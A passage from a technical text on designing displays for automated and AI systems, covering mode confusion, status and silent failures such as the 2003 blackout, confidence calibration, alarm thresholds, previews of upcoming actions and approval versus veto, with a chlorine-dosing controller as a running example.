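| 5. Active | Cruise control | The driver sets a speed, or the car slows to the set speed after an override |

Step 2 depends on everything the driver can see or feel. Degani's car had no display, so this meant the main switch and the pedals. He could recognise state 1 from the switch, and state 5 because the car held its speed with his foot off the accelerator. But at 60 mph, with the switch on and his foot on the accelerator, he could not tell states 2, 3 and 4 apart.

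The next table shows steps 3 and 4 for that group, with 40 mph as the stored speed in states 3 and 4. Andre and Degani discuss only the difference between states 2 and 4 when the driver releases the accelerator. The entries for the "resume" and "set speed" buttons are based partly on the assumption that they work as they do in most cars.

| Input or event | 2. Ready | 3. Paused | 4. Overridden | Flag? |
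|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver lifts foot, and speed falls to 40 mph | Car keeps slowing | Car keeps slowing | Car holds 40 mph | **Yes** |
| Driver presses "resume" | Nothing | Car will hold 40 mph once it slows to that speed | No change | **Yes** |
| Driver brakes | Car slows | Car slows | Car slows, and the state becomes "paused" | No |
| Driver presses "set speed" | Car holds the present speed | Car holds the present speed | Car holds the present speed | No |
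| Driver turns the switch off | Cruise control off | Cruise control off | Cruise control off | No |

The first row is Degani's cruise control example, a design likely to cause an accident eventually. Even a driver who perfectly understood the cruise control could not have predicted from the interface whether the car would keep slowing.

A short message would tell states 2, 3 and 4 apart: "Cruise ready", "Cruise paused, 40 stored" and "Cruise will hold 40 when you slow down". A light that comes on with the main switch would be lit in all three states, so it wouldn't distinguish them. A light for "engaged" would be lit only in state 4. This would fix the first row, but states 2 and 3 would still look the same, and the "resume" button would still have different effects in them.

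The designer could also change the car's behaviour instead of the display, for example by having the car cancel the cruise control after a minute of overriding. At 60 mph, ten miles takes ten minutes, so the car would have cancelled it about nine minutes before Degani's exit. But someone who spent 90 seconds overtaking a line of lorries might expect the cruise control to take over again afterwards. The timer adds a change that the driver didn't command, so the display must show that too, and the designer should add "one minute passes" to the list of events and repeat the check.

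This is easy to do by hand for five states, but ten subsystems with five modes each have nearly ten million combinations, so designers need software to search them. Rosenkrans describes how a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used mathematical methods of this kind on a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance. Their partial analysis found hidden modes, ignored inputs, and missing feedback about the current mode.

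### When the display is correct and the belief is wrong

Degani's check can show that a display gives operators enough information to tell the states apart, but not that they will read or understand it. The throttle label in the Asiana 214 accident, "HOLD", would have passed because it looked different from the other labels, but the pilot misunderstood it.

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that deals directly with beliefs like this. It treats both people and software as controllers, each acting on its own model of the process. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted STPA to find the sources of mode confusion and write requirements that remove them. Their example was the autopilot of the Boeing 777, the type of aircraft in the Asiana accident.

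An analyst could apply the same approach to the cruise control. The loss to prevent is a crash at the junction. The driver lifts a foot off the accelerator to slow down, which is unsafe if the cruise control is still engaged at a speed too high for the bend. Drivers would do this if they believed the car would keep slowing.

The analyst then asks why they might believe that. One driver may have forgotten the cruise control, as Degani did. Another may remember it but think that pressing the accelerator cancels it, because pressing the brake does. An "engaged" light would remind the first driver. The second might mistake the light for a fault warning or wonder what it meant, but a message saying "Cruise will hold 40 when you slow down" would correct the mistake. The analysis therefore produces a requirement about the display's wording, which Degani's check would not.

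The two methods work well together. Degani's check is exhaustive if the list of states and events is complete, but it assumes the operator understands the display. STPA allows for misunderstandings, but only those the analysts think of, so they should also ask operators to explain what each label means.

### What to put on a mode display

Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Each rule below addresses at least one of these conditions.

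Having fewer modes gives operators less to learn and makes them less likely to confuse one mode with another. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, but acknowledge that different customers want different functions and that the most efficient method varies with the situation. A typical airliner had about 25 modes in 2004. Boeing researchers later proposed a design for future aircraft with seven modes and with indications, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", that describe the flight path.

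Mauro and colleagues, by contrast, argue that nobody can make the automation much simpler, because it has to cope with a complex environment, and that pilots need better training instead. The Boeing proposal is more compatible with this view than it seems, because it reduces the number of modes pilots have to deal with but may leave the software behind them as complicated as before. The danger is that a simple label can cover states that behave differently, as the switch in Degani's car did. Under Degani's check, designers can merge two modes under one label if both respond in the same way to everything the operator cares about.

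**The display should always show the current mode.** Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend this in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, which gives 14 rules of thumb for displays that people use to work with AI and other automation. The mode should appear in a fixed place, if possible close to the control that changes it, so that an operator who presses a button can see whether the mode has changed.

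A display should show a change by adding something rather than removing something. In the simulated flight from Los Angeles, the observer switched off the radio signal guiding the aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice.

Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because operators' eyes are often busy. But a sound for every change would soon become a nuisance, and Jalaeian and colleagues warn against interrupting people more forcefully than necessary. A reasonable compromise is to highlight every change on the screen but use sounds only for changes that the operator didn't command and that affect what they have to do.

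**The display should show what the system will and will not do in the current mode.** Mauro and colleagues think pilots should know four things about each mode: what it controls, which data it uses, which targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches them or fails to. They meant this list as a guide for training, but it is also a good outline for a description on the display. The description should also name anything the system will not do that operators might expect it to, such as controlling the speed.

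**Conditions for a mode change.** Jalaeian and colleagues also want displays to show what conditions will make the system switch modes. The annunciator's armed line names the next mode, but pilots have to know the condition themselves. "Capture altitude at 9,700 feet" would give both the mode and the condition. The display should also show conditions that are unlikely but important, such as the loss of a sensor.

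**The display should show who or what caused the last change.** Woods and Sarter list "How did I get into this mode?" among the questions pilots typically ask. When two people share a system, one may not know what the other has selected, and sometimes neither meant to select anything. Rosenkrans quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer accidentally switched the autopilot from "altitude hold" to "climb" while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. They found out when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude. A message such as "Climb selected on panel, 20 seconds ago" would have shown them what had happened and how to undo it.

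On the chlorine display, the five rules might lead to this:

- **Mode:** automatic dosing by the AI system
- **Does:** changes the dose to keep the outlet at 0.8 mg/L
- **Does not:** stop the supply, or check the analyser against hand samples
- **Ends:** if the analyser reading is more than ten minutes old; the conventional controller then takes over
- **Last change:** 22:14, switched on by the night operator

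An operator at a water plant has time to read five lines, but a pilot on final approach does not. The cockpit version would have to be one short label giving the mode's most important consequence, with the rest available at quieter times.

Alternatively, designers can prevent uncommanded changes altogether by making the system ask first. Sarter and Woods discuss a strict version, in which every member of the team, human or machine, has to agree to each input. They thought this would be counterproductive, because automation is supposed to reduce people's work. Asking first is more practical for a few important changes in a slow process, such as large dose changes at the water plant.

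There is more evidence that these rules identify what goes wrong than that following them fixes it. Jalaeian and colleagues based their rules on a review of 120 articles and revised them after two groups of practitioners, first eight people and then 13, used them to evaluate designs. They say the rules still need testing in practice.

### Modes in learned systems

Degani's check starts with a list of the machine's states. Engineers can write this list for a cruise control, but not for a large neural network, whose behaviour can change without a move from one named state to another. The chlorine controller might respond more strongly to ammonia in cold water than in warm, or more strongly after an update than before it, while the screen continues to show "automatic dosing".

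Designers can still define modes by what the system is allowed to do and the range in which it may operate. Conventional software around the model then enforces these limits. The water plant could have one mode in which the AI system only recommends a dose, and another in which it sets the dose itself between 1.5 and 3.0 mg/L. Software agents can have similar permission modes.

Because engineers write these outer rules, they can list the states and run the check on them. Suppose the model calculates a dose of 3.4 mg/L during a storm, and the outer software limits it to 3.0. The screen shows "automatic dosing", as it does when the model is free to raise the dose. If the river then gets dirtier, a model that is free to raise the dose will do so, but at the limit the dose will stay at 3.0 and the chlorine will fall. This difference matters to the operator, so the check flags the two states.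 A separate label, "Automatic dosing, at upper limit", with the model's calculated dose beside it, would fix this.

Operators cannot predict from limits like these what the system will do within them. The model could choose 1.6 mg/L one night and 2.9 mg/L the next in similar water without any change of mode. Designers can also limit the conditions in which the model may act, for example by switching it to recommendations when the water is colder than any in its tests. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that automation cannot reliably detect when it no longer matches the world, so this switch should not depend on the model's own judgement. Nor should it depend only on the model's sensors, since a faulty thermometer would give the model and the switch the same wrong reading.

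Software updates need different treatment because the ambiguity they create, though similar to that of the cruise control, arises over time. The screen looks the same before and after the update, but the system behaves differently. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that displays help people predict how automation is changing over time as well as what it will do next. A display could do this by announcing an update as a change of mode, with the date, who installed it and what the system now does differently.

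The last of these is the hardest, because developers may not know it themselves. They can learn some of it by giving the old and new versions the same recorded readings and comparing their decisions. If the plant replayed 2,000 decisions from the past year and the versions differed noticeably on 60, nearly all in cold water, the notice could read "Since Tuesday: doses up to 0.3 mg/L higher when the water is below 8 °C". This is far more useful to the operator than a version number. Changing a language model's instructions or data sources can alter its behaviour as much as replacing the model, so these changes should get the same comparison and notice.

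Replaying covers only conditions that the plant has recorded, so the system may still surprise operators in a rare storm. It also compares single decisions, whereas in real use a different dose at midnight would change the readings that the system uses to set its dose at one o'clock. A system that learns continuously also has no release date to announce. Its developers could instead run it on a fixed set of cases every week and post a notice whenever its answers have changed by more than an agreed amount since the last notice.

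## Showing system status, confidence and limits

The label "automatic dosing" is correct for the chlorine controller whether its analyser is clean or clogged with silt, so the operator also needs to know the controller's status. The display should distinguish at least five conditions, because each calls for a different response.

| Condition | At the water plant | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
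| Working | Readings are fresh and the dose is well within its range | Carry on |
| Working on poor data | The analyser's last reading is eight minutes old | Check the water by hand |
| Near its limits | The dose is 3.8 mg/L and the pump's maximum is 4.0 | Prepare to stop the supply |
| Stopped | The program has crashed and the pump is repeating the last dose | Set the dose herself |
| Display frozen | The program may be fine, but the screen has not changed since 02:10 | Ignore the screen and read the instruments directly |

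The screen could show a steady "0.8 mg/L" in all five conditions. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites evidence that people can often make up for an unreliable system by paying more attention when it is likely to have difficulties, but only if they know when that is.

The last two conditions are the easiest to miss. When a plant's alarm program crashes, operators see no alarms and little change on the screen, just as they would on a calm night with a healthy plant. A *silent failure* like this gives no signal, so operators mistake it for normal operation.

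### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the control room of the utility FirstEnergy had been without working alarms for most of the afternoon.

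The alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up, and the software produced no further output. It could have included a function to warn operators when it failed, but FirstEnergy's version did not.

| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | Nothing |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a shared line that had briefly disconnected | The operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue the report |
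| 14:41 | The server running the alarms failed, and its backup failed 13 minutes later | The computers paged the support staff, who did not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A major transmission line touched a tree and disconnected | Nothing |
| 15:08 | Support staff restarted the main server, but the alarms remained frozen | Nothing |
| 15:19 | AEP phoned again about the shared line | An operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem |
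| 15:32 | A second major line touched a tree and disconnected | Nothing |
| 15:41 | The shared line disconnected for good | AEP told them four minutes later |
| 15:42 | An operator told support staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers" | At least one operator now suspected the computers |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnected, and the blackout spread | |

The first recorded suspicion came 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives the delay as more than 90 minutes.

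Most of the control system was still collecting accurate data after 14:14. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the other screens by hand, though slowly. Instead they took the lack of alarms as evidence that their callers were wrong. The room also had paper charts that recorded the load on the system. When the servers failed, the paper kept moving and the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, but there is no sign that anyone noticed.

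The lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them, not because of the alarm failure. The first line was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load when it touched a tree. FirstEnergy had also failed to study how vulnerable the Cleveland area was, and the regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), also had faulty monitoring tools.

Working alarms would have given the operators a chance, however. Just before 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. After the first line failed, it no longer could, and the rules required FirstEnergy to make it secure again within 30 minutes. The second line failed after 26 minutes. According to later computer modeling, cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the fourth line, though perhaps not the third. The operators might not have taken this drastic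 step even with working alarms, but without them they had no reason to consider it.

### Showing that the data are live

The simplest remedy is to show when each value was last updated. Designers can give this as a time ("updated 02:10") or an age ("3 seconds old"). An age is easier to read, but if the whole screen freezes, it will keep showing "3 seconds old". A time stays correct, and the operator can compare it with a clock on the wall. A clock on the same screen may freeze too.

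Operators may not make this comparison on a quiet night, so the plant also needs a health signal from outside the monitored system. In a common design, the program sends a signal, or *heartbeat*, every few seconds to a separate device called a *watchdog*. Each heartbeat restarts a countdown on the watchdog, which sounds an alarm if the countdown reaches zero. If the program fails and stops sending, the alarm sounds without the program having to detect its own failure.

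*TOP-010-1*, a reliability standard introduced after the 2003 blackout, requires grid operators in North America to install a monitor that notifies their system operators when the alarm processor fails. In 2003, the automatic pages went only to the support staff. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples of such monitors, and explains that a stalled alarm processor must not stop the monitor too. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor, but NERC removed the word, so a utility may run the monitor as an application within the same system. A separate device is safer, because a monitor on the same server can fail along with the alarms.

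A heartbeat shows that a program is running but not that it is doing its job. When FirstEnergy's support staff restarted the server at 15:08, the start-up checks showed every expected process running, and the staff concluded that they had fixed it. They could have tested it better by sending a dummy alarm through the whole system and asking an operator whether it had appeared. A designer can automate this test by sending a labelled alarm every few minutes and having the watchdog check that it reaches the screen. For an AI system, a designer can similarly give a test copy of the model a stored set of readings every hour and compare its output with the expected one.

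The display should also show the quality of each reading next to its value. NERC lists four kinds of data that may need a flag or a colour code: values outside a set range, values that have not changed within a set time, values entered by hand over the measured ones, and values suspect for some other reason. On the chlorine display, "0.8 mg/L, entered by hand at 01:40" would stop the operator from mistaking an old sample for a live reading.

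An analyser that has drifted can pass all these checks, since its readings are recent and within range. Detecting the drift requires comparing the readings with another source, such as a hand sample. NERC applies a similar idea to calculated results, which utilities can check against live data. The water plant could show the controller's forecast from an hour ago beside the current reading, so the operator would see if they began to differ.

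With some AI systems, the quality of the input depends on the user. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors using AI to look for signs of disease in the gullet, suggests an indicator of input quality. It might include how fast the examiner moves the camera and how long the inspection lasts. A doctor who saw the message "moving too fast for a reliable result" could slow down at once.

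### Showing the margin that is left

A controller can mask a disturbance only while it still has *authority*, or room to act. The display should show how much authority remains and how long it will last at the present rate of use.

The controller may have several limits, and the display should show the one it will reach first. In the storm example, the dose is 2.8 mg/L and rising by 0.3 mg/L an hour, so the pump will reach its maximum in four hours. But if software limits the AI system to 3.0 mg/L, the system will be unable to raise the dose any further after 40 minutes. An operator who saw only the pump's four-hour margin might leave to take a sample when she should stay to raise the software limit.

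The time until the dose reaches the software limit is a forecast, so a range is better than a single figure. If the dose might rise by 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L an hour, it will reach the limit in 30 to 60 minutes, and the operator can plan for 30.

A learned system has another margin, the distance between current conditions and those in which engineers tested it. "Water 5 °C, tested down to 4 °C" is a useful warning on a cold night. But such a warning covers only conditions that somebody thought to measure, and an unusual combination of temperature and ammonia could be new to the model even if each reading was within its tested range.

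### Calibrated confidence

Displays may also show how confident the AI system is in its output. A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose the chlorine controller predicts every hour whether the water will stay within limits, and the display shows 90 per cent confidence for 200 of these predictions. If the figure is calibrated, about 180 of them will be right. If only 150 are right, one prediction in four is wrong, and an operator who believes the display will expect only one error in ten.

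The plant needs enough cases to check this. If it looked at only 20 predictions and found 16 right, it could not conclude much, because a perfectly calibrated system would get 16 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time.

An average can also conceal large differences between conditions. The 200 predictions might break down like this:

| Conditions | Predictions shown at 90% | Right | True rate |
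|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| After storms | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

Changing the label from 90 to 75 per cent would make it right on average but wrong in both kinds of weather. The plant should check calibration separately for the conditions where mistakes matter most.

A confidence figure can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If a controller showed 75 per cent for every prediction and was right 75 per cent of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use the figure to decide which predictions to check.

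Designers cannot assume that a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites 2017 work by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated and give many wrong answers with high confidence.

### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

A model's confidence is least reliable when the situation is unlike the training data. The model computes its confidence from the same learned patterns as its answer, so if those patterns do not fit the new situation, both can be wrong. Developers also tend to check calibration on cases similar to the training data, so results obtained with ordinary river water may not apply during the first flood in 30 years.

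Many classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list. The model in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) sorted breast ultrasound images into healthy, benign and malignant, with a probability for each. A model like this has no option for an image that shows something else, so it divides its probability among the three categories and may still give one of them a high probability. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* described the same problem: "The software will never say that it doesn’t know."

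One solution is to check separately whether the current situation resembles those in which engineers tested the system. If it does not, the display should replace the confidence figure with a message such as "Outside tested range: confidence unknown". An operator who sees a figure of 60 per cent may well trust it too much when nobody knows how accurate it is.

HFES recommends that AI also act in a less risky way when it is uncertain. Designers have to decide in advance which actions are less risky, and this is not obvious at the water plant because too much chlorine and too little are both harmful. Limiting the AI system to small changes would prevent a large overdose but could leave the dose too low in a storm.

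### Experiments on showing uncertainty

An effective confidence display should help operators catch more of the system's errors without leading them to reject more of its correct answers. Few of the experiments below measured both effects, and their results conflict.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. Some of those wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display was misleading. The researchers then added explanations of the uncertainty, which had mixed effects when a wrong prediction had a low uncertainty score. In four of these instances, an expert became more confident in the wrong answer, each time because the explanation matched the expert's own sources of doubt.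 The study was designed to test the explanations, and five people are too few to estimate how often experts would make such mistakes.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reported a more encouraging result. Nine physicians made 270 evaluations of outlines that a model had drawn on spinal scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This is an improvement if they spent less time on good outlines, but they could also have been accepting bad outlines more readily.

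In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the quality of the explanation substantially affected whether people switched their answers. The displayed confidence was not a strong predictor of switching.

Rezaeian and colleagues had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnose ultrasound images with and without AI advice. High confidence scores increased trust but led to overreliance, which reduced diagnostic accuracy. When scores were low, the clinicians trusted and agreed with the system less and took longer. The model was right only 81 per cent of the time overall, so its answers were worth checking. Images with low scores may also have been harder to diagnose, which could explain some of the extra time. All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons between displays.

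Drivers have little time to interpret a confidence value, and seeing one may slow their decisions. *Can you rely on me* reports a driving simulator study with 49 people in which the car's prediction of a pedestrian's behaviour was uncertain. Drivers took longer to enter their own decision to stop or drive on when the car displayed its intended decision with a confidence value. Peintner, Manger and Riener (2025) also found that drivers tended to take longer to choose when shown the automation's decision and confidence. The delay may be harmless if the car has already chosen correctly, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 14 metres with every extra second.

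Earlier driving studies found different effects of displaying uncertainty on trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased both trust and situation awareness. When Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars instead, drivers trusted the automation less but took control sooner. The second result is better when a car is about to fail, so higher trust is a poor measure of success. Uncertainty information has also led to safer takeovers in a simulator, but it significantly increased workload.

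McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots continually updated information about a decision aid's confidence. Rezaeian and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such updates help people match their trust to the system's reliability. This is plausible because an average reliability figure learned in training doesn't show which moments need more attention.

These experiments do not justify adding a percentage to every output. A designer who has a calibrated figure should test whether operators use it well, including in cases where the system reports high confidence but is wrong. The reason for low confidence may be more useful than the figure. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations help most when they show where and why the AI might fail. The chlorine display, for example, might show "Forecast doubtful: ammonia reading is three hours old".

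### When status should become an alert

A status display works only when somebody looks at it. If the operator checks the main screen every 20 minutes, a fault that needs attention within 10 minutes should trigger an alert. For a fault that can wait until morning, a line on the screen is enough.

The difficulty is that failures are rare, and even a good detector will then give mostly false alerts. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of failures and gives a false alert in 5 per cent of normal periods, and that one period in 1,000 contains a failure. In 100,000 periods:

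- 100 contain a failure, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 99,900 are normal, and the detector gives a false alert in 4,995 of them.
- It gives 5,094 alerts in all, of which 99 are right, or about 2 per cent.

If each period lasts ten minutes, the plant has about one failure and 50 false alerts a week. An operator who ignored every alert would be right 98 per cent of the time. This can lead to *alarm fatigue*, in which people respond more slowly, or stop responding, because most earlier alarms did not matter.

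The same detector is very informative when it is quiet. It misses only one failure in the 100,000 periods, so a period without an alert has about a 1 in 95,000 chance of containing one. But if the detector has stopped running, the chance is back to 1 in 1,000, and the operator cannot tell from the silence that it has stopped, as happened at FirstEnergy.

### Thresholds and graded alerts

Designers can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, which usually means missing more failures. They can also require two detectors to agree before an alert is given. The table compares these options. It assumes that the stricter detector catches 90 per cent of failures and gives false alerts in 0.1 per cent of normal periods, and that the paired detectors are each as good as the original and make their errors independently.

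| Design | Failures caught (of 100) | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Stricter threshold | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two detectors that must agree | 98 | 250 | 28% |

The pair of detectors looks like the best compromise, but detectors are seldom fully independent. Two detectors that read the same analyser will often be wrong at the same time, as the two position estimates on the Royal Majesty were.

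The right threshold depends on how long it takes to check each alert. With the original detector, the operator gets about 50 false alerts for every failure caught. If she can dismiss each one by glancing at a second gauge, the false alerts may be worth tolerating to keep unsafe water out of people's homes. If each one requires a 25-minute walk to the sampling point, she would spend about 21 hours walking for each failure caught. The stricter detector would cut the walking to about half an hour, but would miss ten failures in 100 instead of one.

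Alerts also have to make sense without the operator looking anything up. In 2003, MISO's alarms registered breakers opening on FirstEnergy's lines, but MISO's operators missed them. Each alarm identified only the breaker, so the operators had to look up which line it belonged to. At about 15:00, MISO's analysis program listed several hundred limits that could be exceeded if one more failure occurred. Only some were on FirstEnergy's system, so FirstEnergy's problems were easy to overlook.

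EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), guidance for nuclear plants from an electricity research institute, describes alarms as a way to help operators detect abnormal conditions that require their attention. By that standard, a message that requires nothing from the operator should not sound an alarm. Designers can instead grade alerts, so that weak or early evidence changes only the screen. For an analyser that normally updates every minute, the grades might be:

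| Age of the reading | What the operator sees or hears |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 minutes | The value in normal type, with its time |
| 2 to 5 minutes | The value in grey, marked "old reading" |
| 5 to 10 minutes | One chime, and "Analyser not responding. Conventional controller takes over at 02:24" |
| Over 10 minutes | A repeating alarm until she acknowledges it, and "Conventional controller dosing. Check analyser" |

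The watchdog should run the last two steps, because a frozen display could not change its own colours or messages.

A reading that hovers around a threshold can set off the same alarm dozens of times. To prevent this, designers can set different levels for starting and clearing the alarm. A low-chlorine alarm, for example, might start at 0.50 mg/L but clear only when the reading rises above 0.55. Acknowledging the alarm should stop the sound but leave the message on the screen until the chlorine recovers, so that an operator who silenced it to make a phone call still has a reminder of the fault.

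## Showing upcoming actions and handing back control

A low-chlorine alarm sounds after the chlorine has fallen. Control screens also mostly show the present or the past, so operators who rely on them can respond to the system's actions only after those actions have begun.

Suppose a faulty reading leads the chlorine controller to plan a cut in the dose at 02:10, from 2.0 to 1.0 mg/L. The water uses up 1.2 mg/L, so no chlorine will be left at the outlet. The operator looks at the screen every 20 minutes, most recently at 02:09. At 02:29 she sees the lower dose and restores it, but 19 minutes' worth of underchlorinated water is already in the tank. She has to stop the supply before that water starts to leave at 02:50. If the screen had shown the planned change from 01:45, she would have seen the notice at 01:49 and again at 02:09, and could have cancelled the change. A notice without an alert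 therefore has to stay on the screen for longer than the operator's usual gap between checks.

### What to show about the next action

The display should give the next action, its time or trigger, its expected effect, and a way to stop or change it. It should also show what will happen if nobody responds. After a storm, when the river is clearing and the water is using up less chlorine, the panel might read:

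- **Next:** cut the dose from 2.8 to 2.0 mg/L
- **When:** 02:10, if you approve
- **Reason:** the water is using up less chlorine
- **Expected effect:** 0.8 mg/L at the outlet from 02:50
- **If nobody answers:** cut to 2.5 only, giving 1.3 mg/L at the outlet
- **Stop or change:** hold at 2.8, or set another dose

The expected effect is also useful after the change. If the outlet reading is not about 0.8 soon after 02:50, the operator knows that the forecast or one of the readings was wrong.

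### Previews in aircraft and air traffic control

Airliners have had previews for decades. The navigation display draws the programmed route ahead of the aircraft and, on many types, an arc across the map where the aircraft will reach the altitude the pilot has selected. If an aircraft is climbing from 8,000 feet to 10,000 at 2,000 feet a minute, with a ground speed of 300 knots, it will reach 10,000 feet in one minute, so the arc lies five nautical miles ahead. If the crew have to be at that altitude within three miles, they can see from the arc that the climb is too slow. Some aircraft also have a side view of the planned path, with the terrain below it.

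The arc is accurate only if the aircraft keeps climbing at its present rate. It does not show whether the autopilot will level off at 10,000 feet, so pilots still need to check the armed line of the mode display.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a rules-based program that extends previews to a whole sector of airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided lanes. Mallard is still in development and runs in a simulator. Every few seconds it simulates up to an hour of flight for all the aircraft in the sector, including cases in which the wind changes, a pilot responds late or radio contact fails. If two aircraft would come too close, it tries standard solutions in ranked order, such as moving both to parallel lanes or sending one lower. It simulates the whole sector again after each attempt and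 accepts the first complete plan that keeps all the aircraft far enough apart.

Mallard ties its instructions to conditions instead of clock times. Suppose two aircraft 60 nautical miles apart are flying towards each other in parallel lanes, with a combined speed of 900 knots. They will pass in four minutes and can then return to their usual route. If the wind cuts their combined speed to 840 knots, they will pass 17 seconds later. An instruction to return "after four minutes" would then turn them back with four nautical miles still to go before passing, while an instruction to return "once they have passed" would still be correct. The controller needs to see both the condition, which determines when the action happens, and an estimated time, because a condition alone is hard to plan around.

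The proposed working display shows the planned path of every aircraft, marked with Mallard's predictions of where each condition will be met. It also lists instructions that are ready for the controller to review and issue, and gives alerts for conflicts, with suggested solutions. The designers thought that showing Mallard's reasoning would be an unnecessary burden during routine work, so they put it in a separate, more detailed view for training and for controllers who want to query a decision.

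This division is reasonable for checking whether a plan is safe, since a controller can judge from the paths alone whether aircraft will stay apart. It is less helpful to a controller who wants a different plan. Mallard tries a descent before a climb, so a descent on the screen may mean that the higher level is occupied or only that Mallard tried descending first. If controllers could call up a short reason in one step, they could see why Mallard chose the descent.

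Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both views but have not yet tested them with controllers. UK controllers reviewed the agent's decision logic and found it broadly similar to their own reasoning. This is encouraging about the plans, but it does not show that controllers would spot a bad plan on the display. How much information to show and how controllers should override a suggestion are still open questions.

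### Approval or veto

Cars also show planned manoeuvres on a screen. In 2018 Tesla introduced a function that suggested lane changes on US motorways, displayed each one and waited for the driver to confirm it with the indicator stalk. A 2019 update let drivers turn off the confirmation step, so that the car announced each lane change and then made it. The display could stay much the same, but if the driver did nothing, the car now changed lanes instead of staying in its lane.

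| | Waits for approval | Goes ahead unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The action does not happen | The action happens |
| Suits actions that | Are hard to undo and can safely wait | Are easy to undo or dangerous to delay |
| Depends on | Someone being there to answer in time | Someone having noticed, with time to object |
| At the water plant | Restarting the supply after contamination | Stopping the supply when chlorine is too low |

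Requiring approval can be less safe than letting the system act. In the storm example, holding the dose at 2.8 mg/L after the water's chlorine use has fallen to 1.2 would leave 1.6 at the outlet, above the plant's limit of 1.5. If the operator is away taking a sample, a system that waits for her approval will exceed the limit. The panel above avoids this by making a small cut without her and leaving the larger one for her approval. Designers should work out what would happen in each case if the operator didn't respond before choosing whether the system should then act or wait.

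The cruise ship Viking Sky shows what can happen when people have neither option. In March 2019 all its engines stopped in a storm off Norway with more than 1,300 people on board. Automatic protection had shut them down because the oil tanks were only 28 to 40 per cent full and the ship's rolling had interrupted the supply of lubricating oil. The ship came within a boat's length of the rocks. Porathe (2022) suggests in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* that the crew should perhaps have been able to keep the engines running for the 30 to 40 minutes needed to cross the exposed stretch, even at the risk of ruining them. A veto would have helped only if the engines could have run that long without a steady supply of oil. A warning before the crossing that heavy rolling could trigger a shutdown might have been more useful, because the crew could still have added oil or waited for better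 weather.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets rules for this choice in systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. UNECE is the United Nations body that hosts the international forum on vehicle regulations. The original text distinguished manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the system starts after giving sufficient notice. The car may not begin any of them if it detects that the driver is disengaged. This is a sensible condition for any veto, because someone who is not paying attention may fail to object without having agreed.

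Confirmation also expires under the regulation. Before changing lanes, the car has to check again that the new lane is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still applies. At the water plant, an approval given at 01:40 for a change at 02:10 should also lapse if the river gets dirty again before then.

Operators who are asked for approval too often will learn to press "yes" without reading, so designers should require approval only for actions that operators sometimes reject.

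### Stopping or changing the plan

An operator who dislikes an upcoming action needs a better option than an emergency stop, which often leaves the whole job undone. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions as temporary changes, after which the automated system resumes its work. For example, the driver of a self-parking car can pause it while small children walk past. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can briefly take over the steering or tell the car to turn back earlier this time.

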